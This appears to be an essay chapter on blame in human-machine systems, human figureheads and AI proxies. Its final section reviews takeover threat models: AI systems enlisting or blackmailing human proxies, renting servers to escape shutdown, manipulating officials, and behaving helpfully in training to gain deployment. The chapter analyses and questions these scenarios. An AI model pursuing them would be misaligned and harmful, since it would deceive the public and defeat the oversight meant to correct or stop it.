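Elish chose accidents that illustrate the moral crumple zone, so they can't show how common it is. The legal scholar Avery, in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, looked for it in experiments with Americans eligible for jury service. Avery calls the tendency to over-blame a person who takes over from a machine "fumble bias".

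In the first experiment, 30 people read 16 reports of crashes in which a car's AI had told the driver to take over. They rated who was at fault from 0 (definitely the human driver) to 100 (definitely the AI), and the average was 12.5. The reports varied in how hard the situation was, how much practice the driver had and how much time passed before the crash, but none averaged above 28. Two further groups of 30 compared the driver with the AI's developers or the company that made it, and their averages were almost the same (12.5 and 15.4). Another 35 people gave similar answers whether they were asked about fault, cause, blame or legal liability.

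These scores are striking but hard to interpret, because nobody knows what the right score would be. In some of the reports, the driver had been back at the wheel for half an hour or more before the crash, and blaming the driver may be sensible in those cases.

A second experiment made a better comparison, between advice from an AI and advice from a human expert. In the story, a judge follows advice to set bail at $40,000 for a Black defendant, when $5,000 would have been more usual. The man can't pay and spends a long time in jail before the charges are dismissed. Researchers later conclude that racial bias may have affected the decision. Half of the 130 participants read each version. Avery then repeated the AI version with 80 new people, and told half of them about research showing that people who take over from a machine tend to perform badly.

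| Version of the story | Average score (0 = the judge is at fault, 100 = the adviser is) |
|---|---|
| AI adviser | 37.6 |
| Human adviser | 46.8 |
| AI adviser, new participants | 38.3 |
| AI adviser, with the research on handoffs explained | 49.4 |

The judge did the same thing in every version but received more of the blame when the adviser was a machine. The difference of about 9 points is moderate, and in a sample this small it could have been much smaller or larger. A score below 50 is not in itself a mistake, since participants had read that the judge was ultimately responsible. The explanation removed the tilt against the judge, but it included the explicit claim that handoffs set people up to fail, so some participants may have just given the answer it suggested.

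Avery attributes the bias to people's beliefs about minds. In an earlier experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving none. Only the assistant had permission, and participants said that the professor had caused the shortage. If people look for a wrongdoer when they look for a cause, they will see a machine as less of a cause, because few think it capable of wrongdoing. Avery's participants rated the AI's moral capacity at 18 out of 100, the human expert's at 50 and the judge's at 63. They also tended to put more blame on those they thought more capable of moral judgement, but the link was weak and does not prove causation.

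On this account, a moral crumple zone can form even when no company is trying to protect its product. Avery's participants had no reason to defend the AI, but they still blamed the nearest person instead.

### When both make a mistake

The most detailed evidence on how people divide blame between humans and machines comes from five studies by Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020). Participants read about imaginary cars that had killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had one driver who steered and a second who watched and could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame, and in most of the studies also its causal role, on scales up to 100.

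When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver far more, and it made little difference whether the driver was a human or a machine. When both made mistakes, with the first driver heading for the pedestrian and the second failing to intervene, participants blamed the human more, by about 17 points in the first two studies.

It arose because people excused the machine. The second study compared how they rated it (or the company that made it) for the same failure with and without a human in the car:

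| Who was driving | Average blame for the machine |
|---|---|
| The machine alone | 75.6 |
| The machine, with a human watching | 59.5 |
| A human, with the machine watching | 48.5 |

A manufacturer that adds a human supervisor to its car can therefore expect less blame for a fatal error, even if the supervisor does nothing to prevent it.

But the gap between human and machine may be small in the general population. It was about 11 points when participants read about the crash in a realistic newspaper article, and under 3 points when Awad and Levine repeated that study with a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The smaller gap was still statistically reliable, but too small to decide many trials.

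### When the machine takes the blame

Participants blamed the machine more than the human when the machine wrongly took over from a human who was driving correctly. The Therac-25 is a real example of a machine taking the blame. This computer-controlled radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in at least six accidents in the 1980s. If a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine delivered a dose but displayed an error suggesting it had not, so the technician would give another. The New York Times attributed one fatal dose to a "Computer Mistake" in a 1986 headline, and lawsuits were filed against the manufacturer.

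The technicians' actions led directly to the overdoses, so in that sense they were as close to the harm as the operators at Three Mile Island. Elish suggests several reasons why they escaped blame. They had no way of knowing anything was wrong, except from patients who felt pain. The machine had plainly failed to do what its makers intended, whereas at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447 much of the automation had worked as designed. The accidents also became public almost two years after the first overdose, by which time months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Within days of the Uber crash, by contrast, television channels were showing video of Vasquez looking into her lap.

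Who gets blamed depends mainly on whether people think the human missed a chance to prevent the harm. At first, people blame the human more readily than the machine, because a distracted driver is easier to film than a bad rule for classifying pedestrians. An investigation is slow, but it can correct this if it reports before the public has made up its mind.

People with real power can also use a machine to deflect blame. Judges in the United States often see a computed risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant. Awad and Levine mention the suspicion that some judges rely on the scores to reduce their own responsibility if the defendant later commits a crime. In one such case, public attention turned to the algorithm, although the decision was the judge's.

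### The summer reading list

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer supplement that recommended 15 books, 10 of which did not exist. It credited the invented books to real novelists, such as Isabel Allende and Andy Weir. Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, had produced the list with an AI chatbot for King Features, a company that sells ready-made content to newspapers. The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran the list.

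Buscaglia told the news site 404 Media that he normally checked the AI's output but had not this time, and that he was "100 percent" to blame. King Features ended its relationship with him, saying he had broken its AI policy. The Sun-Times first stressed that its newsroom had neither created nor approved the supplement. It later acknowledged that it had printed the pages without editorial review and without telling readers that another company had made them.

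Buscaglia had far more control than anyone in Elish's cases. He decided to use the AI, he could have looked up each title in seconds, and no alarm or faulty gauge misled him. Most of the blame he received was fair, so calling him a moral crumple zone would stretch the term to cover anyone who made a mistake with a computer.

The publishers, King Features and two newspapers, could each have caught the error, but a reader who heard only that a freelancer had used AI would not have learned that nobody at the Sun-Times had read the page. To the extent that blaming Buscaglia drew attention away from that, it protected the publishers' way of working. It did little to protect the reputation of AI, since the invented books became a popular example of its unreliability. This is closer to ordinary scapegoating, although Buscaglia did make the mistake.

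### Cover before, blame after

Human sign-off can provide legitimacy cover before anything goes wrong and make the person who signed off a moral crumple zone afterwards. In 2015, for example, Tesla proposed requiring drivers to approve each automatic lane change by operating the turn signal. Even if the driver doesn't look in the mirror, this approval reassures people before a crash that a human is in charge, and after a crash it is evidence that the driver chose to change lanes.

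Blame and cover both depend on the belief that the person was in control, so showing that the person's role was nominal should weaken both. Avery's last experiment supports this for blame, since people blamed the judge less once they knew how hard it is to take over from a machine. The evidence for cover is only indirect.

If it comes to light that an official had no power to change the decision, the public will probably stop blaming the official and ask who set up the system. If the official had the power and never used it, the sign-off still fails as cover, but the official may look worse. ProPublica's report on Cigna, for example, made the doctors' signatures less reassuring without making the doctors look innocent.

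An organisation therefore has a reason to keep quiet about how little its reviewers can do, even when one of them is in trouble, because defending the reviewer would mean admitting that its safeguard did not work. A reviewer who faces prosecution has a reason to reveal those limits, and the public may first hear at trial how the job was really done. Because Vasquez took a plea agreement, no jury heard the full case against Uber's arrangements.

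A moral crumple zone can also form when nobody was using a human as cover for the machine. Before the accidents, people praised the automation at Three Mile Island and on Airbus planes for needing little from humans. In 1986 an aviation expert said the computers on a new Airbus would protect the passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". After the failures, however, the operators and pilots came to seem as if they had been in control all along.

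### Does blame make people more careful?

Blame can deter carelessness. A safety driver who expects to go to prison for watching television at the wheel has a good reason not to, and excusing everyone who works with a machine would remove that reason. Awad and Levine worry that drivers might even learn to leave a machine's mistakes uncorrected so that the machine takes the blame.

But the threat of blame can change only what the person controls. It might have kept Vasquez off her phone, but it could not have shown the operators at Three Mile Island how much water they had, and it cannot make anyone stay fully alert through dozens of uneventful trips. An Arizona State Law Journal article asks whether it is reasonable to expect any backup driver to respond instantly. In Tempe, the driver needed to pay continuous attention but did not need to respond instantly, because Herzberg was detectable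 for more than five seconds. Uber could have learned from its own video that it was not getting that attention.

Blaming the wrong person can also make others less careful. Until the 1960s, American carmakers largely escaped liability for crash injuries because people blamed crashes on bad driving. It took new laws to make them design cars that protected occupants. Awad and Levine expect juries to be similarly lenient towards makers of automated cars when the driver has also made a mistake, and suggest that national safety rules may be necessary. Avery's results suggest the same, although Avery doubts that manufacturers should pay for every accident after a handoff, since some drivers are negligent.

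After Herzberg's death, Uber put a second person back in each test car, began monitoring drivers' attention and kept the Volvo's emergency braking switched on. Fortune reports that Uber also told the NTSB its revised software would have begun braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the impact. Vasquez could not have made any of these changes, however much she feared being blamed.

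## Human figureheads and spokespeople

A claims reviewer or a safety driver answers for one decision at a time, while a mayor, a minister or a judge holds an office that carries the right to make decisions nobody has anticipated. If someone else makes those decisions, they all go out under the office-holder's name, including the choice of which questions to take up.

### Figureheads, nominees and puppets

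A *figurehead* holds an office and performs its public role while someone or something else makes its decisions. In 1966 Alabama's constitution barred Governor George Wallace from a second consecutive term, so his wife Lurleen ran instead. The couple said openly that he would keep running the state, and she won easily. When she died in 1968, the lieutenant governor took over because Lurleen had legally held the office.

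A *spokesperson* speaks for an office without holding it. When a White House press secretary announces a tariff, people don't assume the press secretary set it. A *nominee* holds legal title on someone else's behalf, often with no public role. A nominee shareholder appears in a company's register while another person collects the dividends and directs the votes. Holding the title can bring legal duties. British law requires every company director to exercise independent judgement, so a nominee director who signs whatever the real owner sends breaches that duty.

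A *puppet* obeys because someone has the means to punish or remove them. The word describes why a person obeys, so a puppet may also be a figurehead or a nominee. A minister who leaves every decision to civil servants out of laziness is a figurehead but not a puppet.

A leader who freely follows advice is not a figurehead. A prime minister who accepts an economist's recommendations 50 times in a row still makes the decisions, as long as she could have refused and understood enough to notice a bad recommendation. Noticing one gets harder as the adviser gets better. A leader who can no longer tell good advice from bad can still refuse it but has no grounds for doing so, and she can gradually become a figurehead even if no one takes any power from her.

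Outsiders often cannot tell an adviser from a hidden office-holder. In July 2025 Aruba's new infrastructure minister said openly that he drew on the expertise of Mike de Meza, a member of parliament. De Meza had been a candidate for minister but had not passed the screening that Aruba's integrity law requires. In the opinion piece *E minister nobo y esun tras di cortina*, Wever-Croes (2025), another member of parliament, objected that de Meza would govern from behind the curtain, and that the constitution forbids members of parliament to hold government posts. The minister's statement is consistent with either taking de Meza's advice or obeying him. But the complaint illustrates one use of a figurehead, which is to give power to someone who could not lawfully hold the office.

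### Bagehot's two parts of a constitution

The journalist Walter Bagehot explained in *The English Constitution* (1867) why a country might keep a figurehead on purpose. He divided a constitution into "dignified" parts, which win people's reverence, and "efficient" parts, which do the governing. In Victorian Britain the Queen headed the dignified part, and the efficient part was the cabinet, the committee of ministers who governed as long as Parliament supported them.

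Bagehot argued that a government has to gain authority before it can use any, and that it gains authority through ceremony. He thought people found a royal family interesting and easy to understand, but that most could not follow how a cabinet depends on a parliamentary majority. So they gave their loyalty to the Queen, and ministers they had barely heard of relied on that loyalty to govern. Bagehot also said the monarch had the rights to be consulted, to encourage and to warn, so the Queen was not quite a pure figurehead. A monarch with decades of experience might well change a minister's mind.

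Bagehot was frank that the system relied on misunderstanding. He wrote that the monarchy acts as a disguise and "enables our real rulers to change without heedless people knowing it". This is close to legitimacy cover, except that the monarchy hides a cabinet rather than a machine. Bagehot approved of the disguise because he had a low opinion of the public's political understanding and feared disorder if people saw through it.

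He had no surveys to show what people believed, and later experience suggests that he overestimated how much the disguise mattered. Britons today generally know that the King does not choose the laws, yet polls still find that more of them want to keep the monarchy than replace it. Ceremony can apparently hold people's loyalty after they understand it, at least when they have had generations to get used to it and can vote out the people who really govern.

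### The publicity test

Royal assent is the step that turns a bill passed by Parliament into law. No monarch has refused it since Queen Anne in 1708, and she did so on her ministers' advice. This is nominal sign-off with an override rate of zero for three centuries, and hardly anyone minds. If a court let software decide its cases and had the judges sign the results as their own, there would be a scandal. The following argument accounts for the difference:

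1. People subject to a decision are entitled to know who makes it, because otherwise they cannot argue with, appeal against or vote out the right person.
2. A purely formal role does not change what is decided. It can change only how people regard the decision.
3. If people know that the role is formal, any respect it earns is respect for the arrangement as it is.
4. If they do not know, some of that respect may rest on a false belief, which those who run the arrangement have encouraged or left uncorrected.
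5. So a formal human role is acceptable only if people would still accept the arrangement when everyone knew how it worked.

The conclusion is a version of Immanuel Kant's test in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), which holds that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it could not survive being made public. Royal assent passes this test because textbooks on British government explain that it is a formality. The secretly automated ruling fails because people who go to court expect a judge to weigh what they say, and many would reject the ruling if they learned that no judge had.

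The test also catches the opposite fault, a role that looks formal but isn't. Under a separate procedure, ministers ask for the monarch's consent before Parliament passes a bill that affects the Crown's interests. In 2021 the Guardian reported, citing papers in the National Archives, that the Queen's lawyer had pressed ministers in 1973 to change a bill that might have revealed her private shareholdings. Buckingham Palace said the consent process was purely formal. If the Guardian's account is right, the Queen had real influence through a procedure the public thought was ceremonial.

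One weakness of the test is that it is hypothetical. Anyone running a secret arrangement can assure themselves that people would accept it if they knew. Evidence that people were told about an arrangement and then accepted it is much stronger, and such evidence exists for royal assent.

A harder objection is that some secrecy is legitimate. Police forces use unmarked cars, which would be useless if everyone could recognise them. But the public knows that unmarked cars exist and can object to the practice, so the rule is public even though each use is secret. A court could do the same by announcing that its judges may consult AI without mentioning it in each case. The announcement would have to be accurate, though, and it would not cover a judge who let the AI decide the case.

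Passing the test also does not make an arrangement good. People put up with things they cannot change, and a majority may be content with a system that treats a minority badly. Alabama's voters knew what they were getting from the Wallaces, but the Wallaces still defeated the purpose of the term limit. The minister in Aruba hid nothing about his adviser, who had nevertheless failed the screening.

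### A judge who could be in the dock

The publicity test alone would let a country hand its criminal trials to software and keep a robed judge to read out the verdicts, provided it did so openly. Kiel Brennan-Marquez, one of the three scholars who made the two-by-two table of apparent and real human involvement, has an argument against this. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), he and Stephen Henderson look for a reason to keep human judges that would hold even if machines made fewer mistakes.

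Their reason is democratic equality. They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to judgement themselves. A juror who convicts a stranger this year could be on trial next year, and knowing that gives the decision a sense of "there but for the grace of God". Citizens who judge each other on these terms are governing themselves. Software has no liberty to lose and cannot stand trial, so a defendant it convicts has not been judged by an equal. They suggest that the legal system will not be ready for software judges until software can also be a defendant.

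The robed judge who only reads out verdicts does not satisfy this requirement. She could be prosecuted and stand in the defendant's place like anyone else, but she has not judged anybody. That possibility matters because it is supposed to affect how she thinks about the case, and she does not think about it. Telling the public about the arrangement doesn't help, because her judgement would still be missing.

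Royal assent is also acceptable on this view, though for a different reason. British courts cannot try the King, so he could never change places with a defendant, but the members of Parliament who decide what the law says could, and they have to live under it. In Bagehot's terms, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's requirement applies to the efficient part of a constitution, and the dignified part can be purely ornamental.

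The requirement is weaker in practice than it sounds. A wealthy judge who sentences a man for stealing food could in law be tried for the same offence, but it is hard to imagine that happening. Also, if software convicted fewer innocent people than a jury of equals, a defendant might sensibly prefer the software. The argument does not establish how many extra wrongful convictions equality is worth. It is most persuasive for the criminal jury, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example, and much less so for a parking fine.

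A defender of automated courts could also say that the equality is between the people who make the rules and the people subject to them. Legislators who set the rules for speed cameras drive on the same roads as everyone else. If citizens choose the software's rules and are all subject to them, they are in a sense judging each other through it. That seems right where the rule settles the case, as with a speed limit, but it is less convincing where somebody has to decide whether a frightened person acted reasonably, because the legislators have left that judgment to be made later.

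### The candidate who promised to obey a chatbot

Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024 openly as a figurehead, promising to let a chatbot do the job. The chatbot, which he called VIC, for "Virtual Integrated Citizen", ran on ChatGPT, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Meet VIC, Wyoming’s First AI Candidate Running For Cheyenne Mayor* (2024). Miller described himself as its "meat avatar".

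Accounts differ slightly on how Miller and the bot would have divided the work. According to NewsNation's *AI chatbot on Wyoming ballot loses mayoral election*, Miller would attend ceremonies while the bot signed or vetoed legislation and made the political decisions. According to StateScoop, Miller would sign the paperwork that made the bot's policies official. The second version is closer to what the law would have allowed. Lee (2024), the clerk of Laramie County, said that no AI candidate was running there because only qualified electors could be candidates. She put Miller on the ballot under his own name because he was not generally known as VIC.

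Voters were well informed about the promise, but Miller received only 327 of 11,036 votes (3%), against 6,286 for Patrick Collins, the sitting mayor. The result is an imperfect measure of opinion on AI mayors because Miller was also an outsider running against an incumbent. In Wyoming Public Media's *Candidate behind 'AI for mayor' loses the primary* (2024), he said he had more or less expected to lose. He later announced a group called the Rational Governance Alliance.

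Miller's promise left it much less clear who would hold power than who would appear to govern. He said that the bot would hold power, but legally it would have been his, and he could have stopped listening to VIC at any time. He had also set the bot up, and whoever writes a chatbot's instructions influences its answers. Fox News' *Wyoming mayor's race sees AI candidate curveball* reports that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, shut down Miller's account during the campaign. Had he been in office, a company in San Francisco could have removed the city's decision-maker without asking anyone in Cheyenne. The publicity test therefore requires telling people both that a machine decides and who can change it or switch it off.

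### Albania's AI minister

In Albania, an AI is the public face, with people behind it. Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on the government's public services website. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his cabinet who would oversee public procurement, the government's buying of goods and building work. According to the Tirana Times, he said that Diella would be immune to bribes and intimidation and would make tenders "100 percent free from corruption". Diella appears on screen as a woman in traditional dress. The actor Anila Bisha has sued the government, saying that it used her face and voice without permission, which the government denies.

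The president's decree of 12 September 2025 appointing Rama also made him legally responsible for Diella. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down that provision and a similar one in the decree appointing the cabinet. On 8 October 2026 the court rejected their request by a majority. In its statement, printed in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), the court said that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers.

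The court gave its full reasons on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that the judges found the "virtual minister" to be a computer program without legal personality, used to process data in tenders, and neither a minister nor a ministry. The court could not review the provisions in the abstract because they gave the prime minister an individual task and laid down no general rule. The constitution's rules on who may become a minister did not apply because nobody had become a minister. Two judges dissented and would have struck down the provisions as unconstitutional.

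Under the court's reading, Rama holds the power and Diella holds no office, which makes Diella something like a spokesperson with a minister's title. The ruling is good for accountability because officials can no longer say that the responsible minister is a program. It also means that the government got the publicity of appointing a minister without having to follow the eligibility rules for ministers.

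Public statements about Diella have moved closer to the legal position. Rama called Diella an AI "instrument" at the United Nations in September 2026, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that the government has promised that Diella's decisions will be open to audit but has yet to explain fully how Diella will oversee tenders.

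Prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the state agency that developed Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They have obtained orders to seize more than €40 million in assets. In August 2026 the investigation was still open and no one had been indicted. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for a scheme to divert public funds. The published allegations do not go that far, since Diella's development is not among the tenders that prosecutors think were rigged.

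The promise that Diella would be incorruptible is undermined by its reliance on people. A program cannot take a bribe, but the staff who choose its data, adjust its settings and act on its results can. Although the legal arrangement now passes the publicity test because the court has explained it, the claim of incorruptibility fails because it impresses people only while they picture Diella working alone.

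### The party that named an AI as leader

A small Japanese party went further than Albania in the title it gave an AI, but gave the AI much less to do. Shinji Ishimaru, a former mayor who had come second in the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo, founded the party, Path to Rebirth, in January 2025. The party won no seats in that summer's elections for the Tokyo assembly and the upper house of parliament, and Ishimaru stepped down. In September the party announced that an AI would be its next leader.

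Koki Okumura, a 25-year-old doctoral student who researched AI at Kyoto University, had won the contest to succeed Ishimaru as party leader. He said he would formally remain leader but act as the AI's assistant. The AI would decide matters such as how to divide the party's resources among its members, but would not tell them what political positions to take. The party had not yet worked out how this would be done.

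As with Miller, a human kept the legal position and openly offered to follow a machine. The public knew this from the first announcement, so nobody had reason to feel deceived. The stakes were also far lower than in Cheyenne, because a party without seats governs no one and members who dislike the AI's decisions can leave, whereas a Cheyenne resident would have to move away. Another Japanese party, Team Mirai, uses AI to engage with voters but has a human leader, Takahiro Anno, who sits in parliament. Anno is taking advice in the ordinary way as long as he weighs what the software produces.

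### Judges who consult AI

Some judges have begun to consult chatbots when they write their rulings. In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders list several who did so openly, beginning with a Colombian judge in 2023. He included ChatGPT's answers in his ruling on whether an autistic boy's family should pay fees for the boy's therapy. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge, asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". He published the exchange in a separate opinion, although the court had decided the case for a different reason. In a 2025 dissent about a dog left in a hot car, a judge on the District of Columbia's appeals court quoted ChatGPT as a guide to what is common knowledge, and the other judges responded in their own opinions.

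In all three cases the judge who appeared to hold the power did hold it, and the public could read what the chatbot had contributed. Colleagues, lawyers and later courts could therefore say that the chatbot was wrong, or that it was not a suitable source to consult.

Schneier and Sanders also point out that a judge may have no duty to disclose such use. Under official guidance, judges in England and Wales are personally responsible for everything issued in their name, but they generally need not describe the research behind a judgment. In 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. They later told a senator that an intern in one office and a law clerk in the other had used AI in drafting, and that the drafts had gone out before the usual checks. Their explanations don't indicate that AI chose who should win. But the parties received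 rulings under a judge's name that contained a machine's mistakes, and they discovered this only because the mistakes were glaring.

The best defence of undisclosed chatbot use is that judges have always had help. Many American judges let law clerks write the first draft of an opinion, and the signed opinion does not mention it. But the public broadly knows about clerks, so the general practice passes the publicity test even though each instance is hidden. The public does not yet have a similar understanding of how judges use chatbots. A model that thousands of judges consult could also put the same error into all their rulings, whereas a clerk's blind spots affect one judge. Schneier and Sanders accept that independent judges may choose their own AI tools, but they worry about one company's product spreading through a whole judiciary.

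Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's requirement allows a judge to use a chatbot as she would a dictionary, but not to paste in the case file and sign what comes back. Between these cases are judges who read a fluent draft, find it persuasive and adopt it. They may not know how much of the judging they did themselves, and their written reasons would not show it, just as the analysts' justifications did not show Claude Code's influence on them. A judge could write down a provisional view before opening the chatbot and keep it with a record of the exchange. An appeal court could then see where, if anywhere, the chatbot had changed her mind.

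## The argument that a dominant AI could rule through people

A *dominant AI* is an AI system, or a group of systems acting as one, that no human institution or rival can overrule. No such AI exists today. Victor Miller could have ignored his chatbot, and OpenAI could shut it off, but nobody could do either to a dominant AI. It could govern openly, or it could leave presidents, ministers and judges in their posts and control their decisions. A *human proxy* is a person through whom an AI exercises power, whether or not the person knows it.

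The argument that a dominant AI would rule through proxies has five premises:

1. People would resist open rule by a machine.
2. They would resist less if humans held the offices.
3. The AI could find or create humans to hold them.
4. It could keep those humans in line and the arrangement unnoticed.
5. All this would cost it less than ruling by force.

If all five premises are true, an AI that sought lasting power over people would have good reason to hold it through human officials. The argument does not establish whether any AI will seek such power. The fourth premise concerns loyalty and secrecy, and the other four do not depend on it.

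### What people would lose

An AI could rule through proxies without making anyone poor or unhappy. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three ways AI could disempower people. *Domination* means an AI has illegitimate power over people, for instance because it can direct what they do without having to consider their interests. *Incapacitation* means people lose the ability to build good daily lives, with food, shelter and friendships. *Disenfranchisement* means humanity no longer influences the decisions that shape civilisation.

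Rule through proxies would involve domination and disenfranchisement, but it would work best without incapacitation, because hungry people look for someone to blame. People could have well-stocked shops and regular elections but no say in their country's future.

These definitions narrowly exclude the case where an AI shapes what people believe and want, and people then steer civilisation accordingly. Bales does not count this as disenfranchisement, since humans still have influence, but thinks it raises similar problems. A minister who sincerely holds views that an AI gave her would be an example.

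Bales argues that an AI might want power over people to use their labour, or to stop them from switching it off or building a rival. Whether either reason applies depends on the AI's goals. A system that only has to judge one share trade in the next minute would not benefit from controlling a government, but one that aims to make as much money as possible, by any method and for as long as it runs, might. Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will develop such open-ended goals, and guesses that they will not seek power insatiably.

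### Would people resist a machine government?

Governments depend on cooperation that they could not force from everyone at once. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even keeping order and collecting taxes rely more on voluntary compliance than on constant coercion. An AI that declared itself the government would give every taxpayer, soldier and clerk a reason to reconsider their cooperation at the same time.

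*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a story that begins when two AI systems with general abilities announce that they are the new government. More than a few per cent of people, but fewer than half, accept them, hoping to ally with a rising power. A world war follows between the people who accept the new rulers and those who reject them. The story illustrates the premise but is not evidence that people would behave this way.

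Some people would welcome a machine government. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes "AI successionists", who are open to AI replacing humanity as we know it, and a 2015 attempt to found a religion, Way of the Future, that would worship an AI godhead. In one survey, a quarter of Europeans favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. People might accept a competent machine more readily if it replaced a corrupt or incompetent government.

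Despite this objection, a weaker form of the first premise still holds, because it does not require a majority to object. A few thousand objectors who run power stations, data centres and army units could make open rule harder even if most other people were content, so the AI would need to consider who objected as well as how many.

### What a human in office changes

The experiments on acceptance only modestly support the second premise, because the gains in acceptance from involving a human were mostly small and participants did not have to obey the decisions they rated.

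A better reason to accept the premise is that tax inspectors and police officers normally obey an office and do not ask where the minister's ideas come from. If a lawfully elected person holds the office, nobody further down has to decide whether to obey a machine. An army officer who would refuse an order from an AI might carry out the same order from a president.

Human office-holders would also make it harder for people to agree that there was anything to resist. Some writers on AI risk argue that a conflict between humanity and an AI would never look like one to the humans involved, because real threats are ambiguous. The AI could have a respectable reason for every step it took, and it would stay useful to many people, so shutting it down would do obvious harm. Someone who was 90 per cent sure of the danger would still hesitate to demand drastic action, for fear of looking foolish. Humanity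 is also split into rival countries, parties and companies, so no single group could respond for everyone. An AI could make itself valuable to some of these rivals, and if its powers became a party-political question, about half of the politicians might defend it. On this view, the decisive moment comes when an AI is too well established to be removed, long before it openly rules.

This explains why people might respond slowly, but it is less convincing as a reason they would never respond. Many people already distrust AI, and a series of smaller accidents could alarm them before any system had secured its power. Governments also sometimes act on weak evidence, especially when they suspect a foreign power.

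A more basic weakness of the second premise is that people also resist human rulers. Revolutions have overthrown many kings and presidents. Putting a human in office removes the complaint that a machine is in charge, but not complaints about high taxes or police violence. If the AI governed badly, however, its proxies could serve as a moral crumple zone, because voters would blame and dismiss the minister while the AI stayed on to advise the next one.

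### Proxies who know

A *witting* proxy knows that they serve an AI. The AI could have paid, persuaded or threatened them, or converted them to the belief that it should rule.

An appendix to Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* gives examples of how AI systems could get people to help them. The systems could teach human allies how to make money, then ask them to buy property and rent servers as a base safe from shutdown. The authorities would find the base hard to detect because it would officially belong to people. The systems could also blackmail political or company leaders, or make honest promises to treat their helpers well once in charge.

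Karnofsky's main argument concerns literal defeat, in which AI systems kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. It holds that systems of merely human ability could do this by weight of numbers, without subtle manipulation. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. By the estimates Karnofsky uses, the computing power that produced the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That is equivalent to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to pay for more copies. Human allies would help them win. This supports the third premise but not the fifth, because AI systems that had already defeated everyone would have no obvious use for a human president.

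*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay, argues that because Lenin and Napoleon gained control of countries with only human abilities, a more capable AI should be able to help a proxy do the same. The AI could also support a "portfolio" of proxies, dropping those who stalled and concentrating on those who advanced. Even if each of 100 proxies had only a 2 per cent chance of taking power, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 87 per cent, assuming their chances were independent.

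The candidates' chances would probably not be independent, because once journalists exposed one, voters would become suspicious of the other 99. Rival candidates could have AI advisers too. The essay reports the objection that power is already close to an efficient market, in which societies notice new tactics and push back. It answers that highly skilled politicians have overcome such resistance in times of crisis, and that AI may itself cause such crises, for instance through mass unemployment. It does not predict that an AI would take power this way, since faster routes may exist.

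How persuasive an AI could become is also uncertain. The essay cites people who wrecked their lives under a chatbot's influence, and suggests that an AI would win converts more easily than a religion does because it would answer its believers' prayers. One reader replied that humans evolved to persuade one another, so machines may surpass them at mathematics before persuasion. The chatbot cases show that AI can influence vulnerable people, often to no one's benefit. Controlling a head of government is much harder, because a leader has advisers, rivals and a great deal to lose. An AI could use money or threats without superhuman persuasion, but the proxy would have to know that someone was paying or threatening them.

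### Proxies who don't know

An *unwitting* proxy keeps their position but comes to depend on an AI's advice. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) sketches how this could happen. People adopt AI systems as personal assistants, which manipulate their emotions, give them biased information and take over increasingly important tasks, including the design of more advanced AI. Eventually the assistants are "effectively in control" of large corporations or other influential organisations, though the managers keep their job titles.

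Ngo and colleagues trace the danger to training. Developers reward a system when human raters approve of its answers, so it can learn to be convincing instead of correct. A system that had also acquired long-term goals of its own would have reason to behave helpfully during training, because helpful systems get deployed widely. Ngo and colleagues offer only weak evidence for AI assistants' influence. Many users of the companion chatbot Replika felt romantic attachments to it, but that doesn't show that people would let a chatbot run a company.

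An AI could gain unwitting proxies without recruiting anyone. If its advice is good, managers and ministers who follow it will tend to outperform those who don't, and boards and voters will promote them. After some years, the people at the top might be those who defer to the AI most readily. An AI that advised many ambitious people could speed this up by helping some more than others, and those who rose would credit their own judgement for their success.

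This would be rubber-stamp review on the scale of a state. Suppose a finance minister has to choose between two tax reforms. An AI has collected the statistics, forecast the effects, written the briefing and drafted both bills. The minister has full legal authority to reject them, which is the first condition of real review. But all her information came from the AI, she cannot check the forecasts, and parliament votes on Thursday. If she overrules the AI and the economy shrinks, her opponents will ask why she ignored it. She may also believe the choice was her own, as many of the analysts who worked with Claude Code did.

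The problem is worse for a state than for a benefits office for three reasons. First, a minister's approvals are harder to check. An auditor can test a clerk by planting errors in the queue, because someone outside the process knows the right answers. Nobody knows the right answer to a tax reform in advance, and a minister makes too few such decisions for anyone to calculate an error rate. Second, the people who would normally challenge the minister, such as auditors, judges and opposition researchers, may consult the same AI. Third, a minister who approves everything can commit the whole country to a mistake, whereas a clerk who does so harms one claimant at a time.

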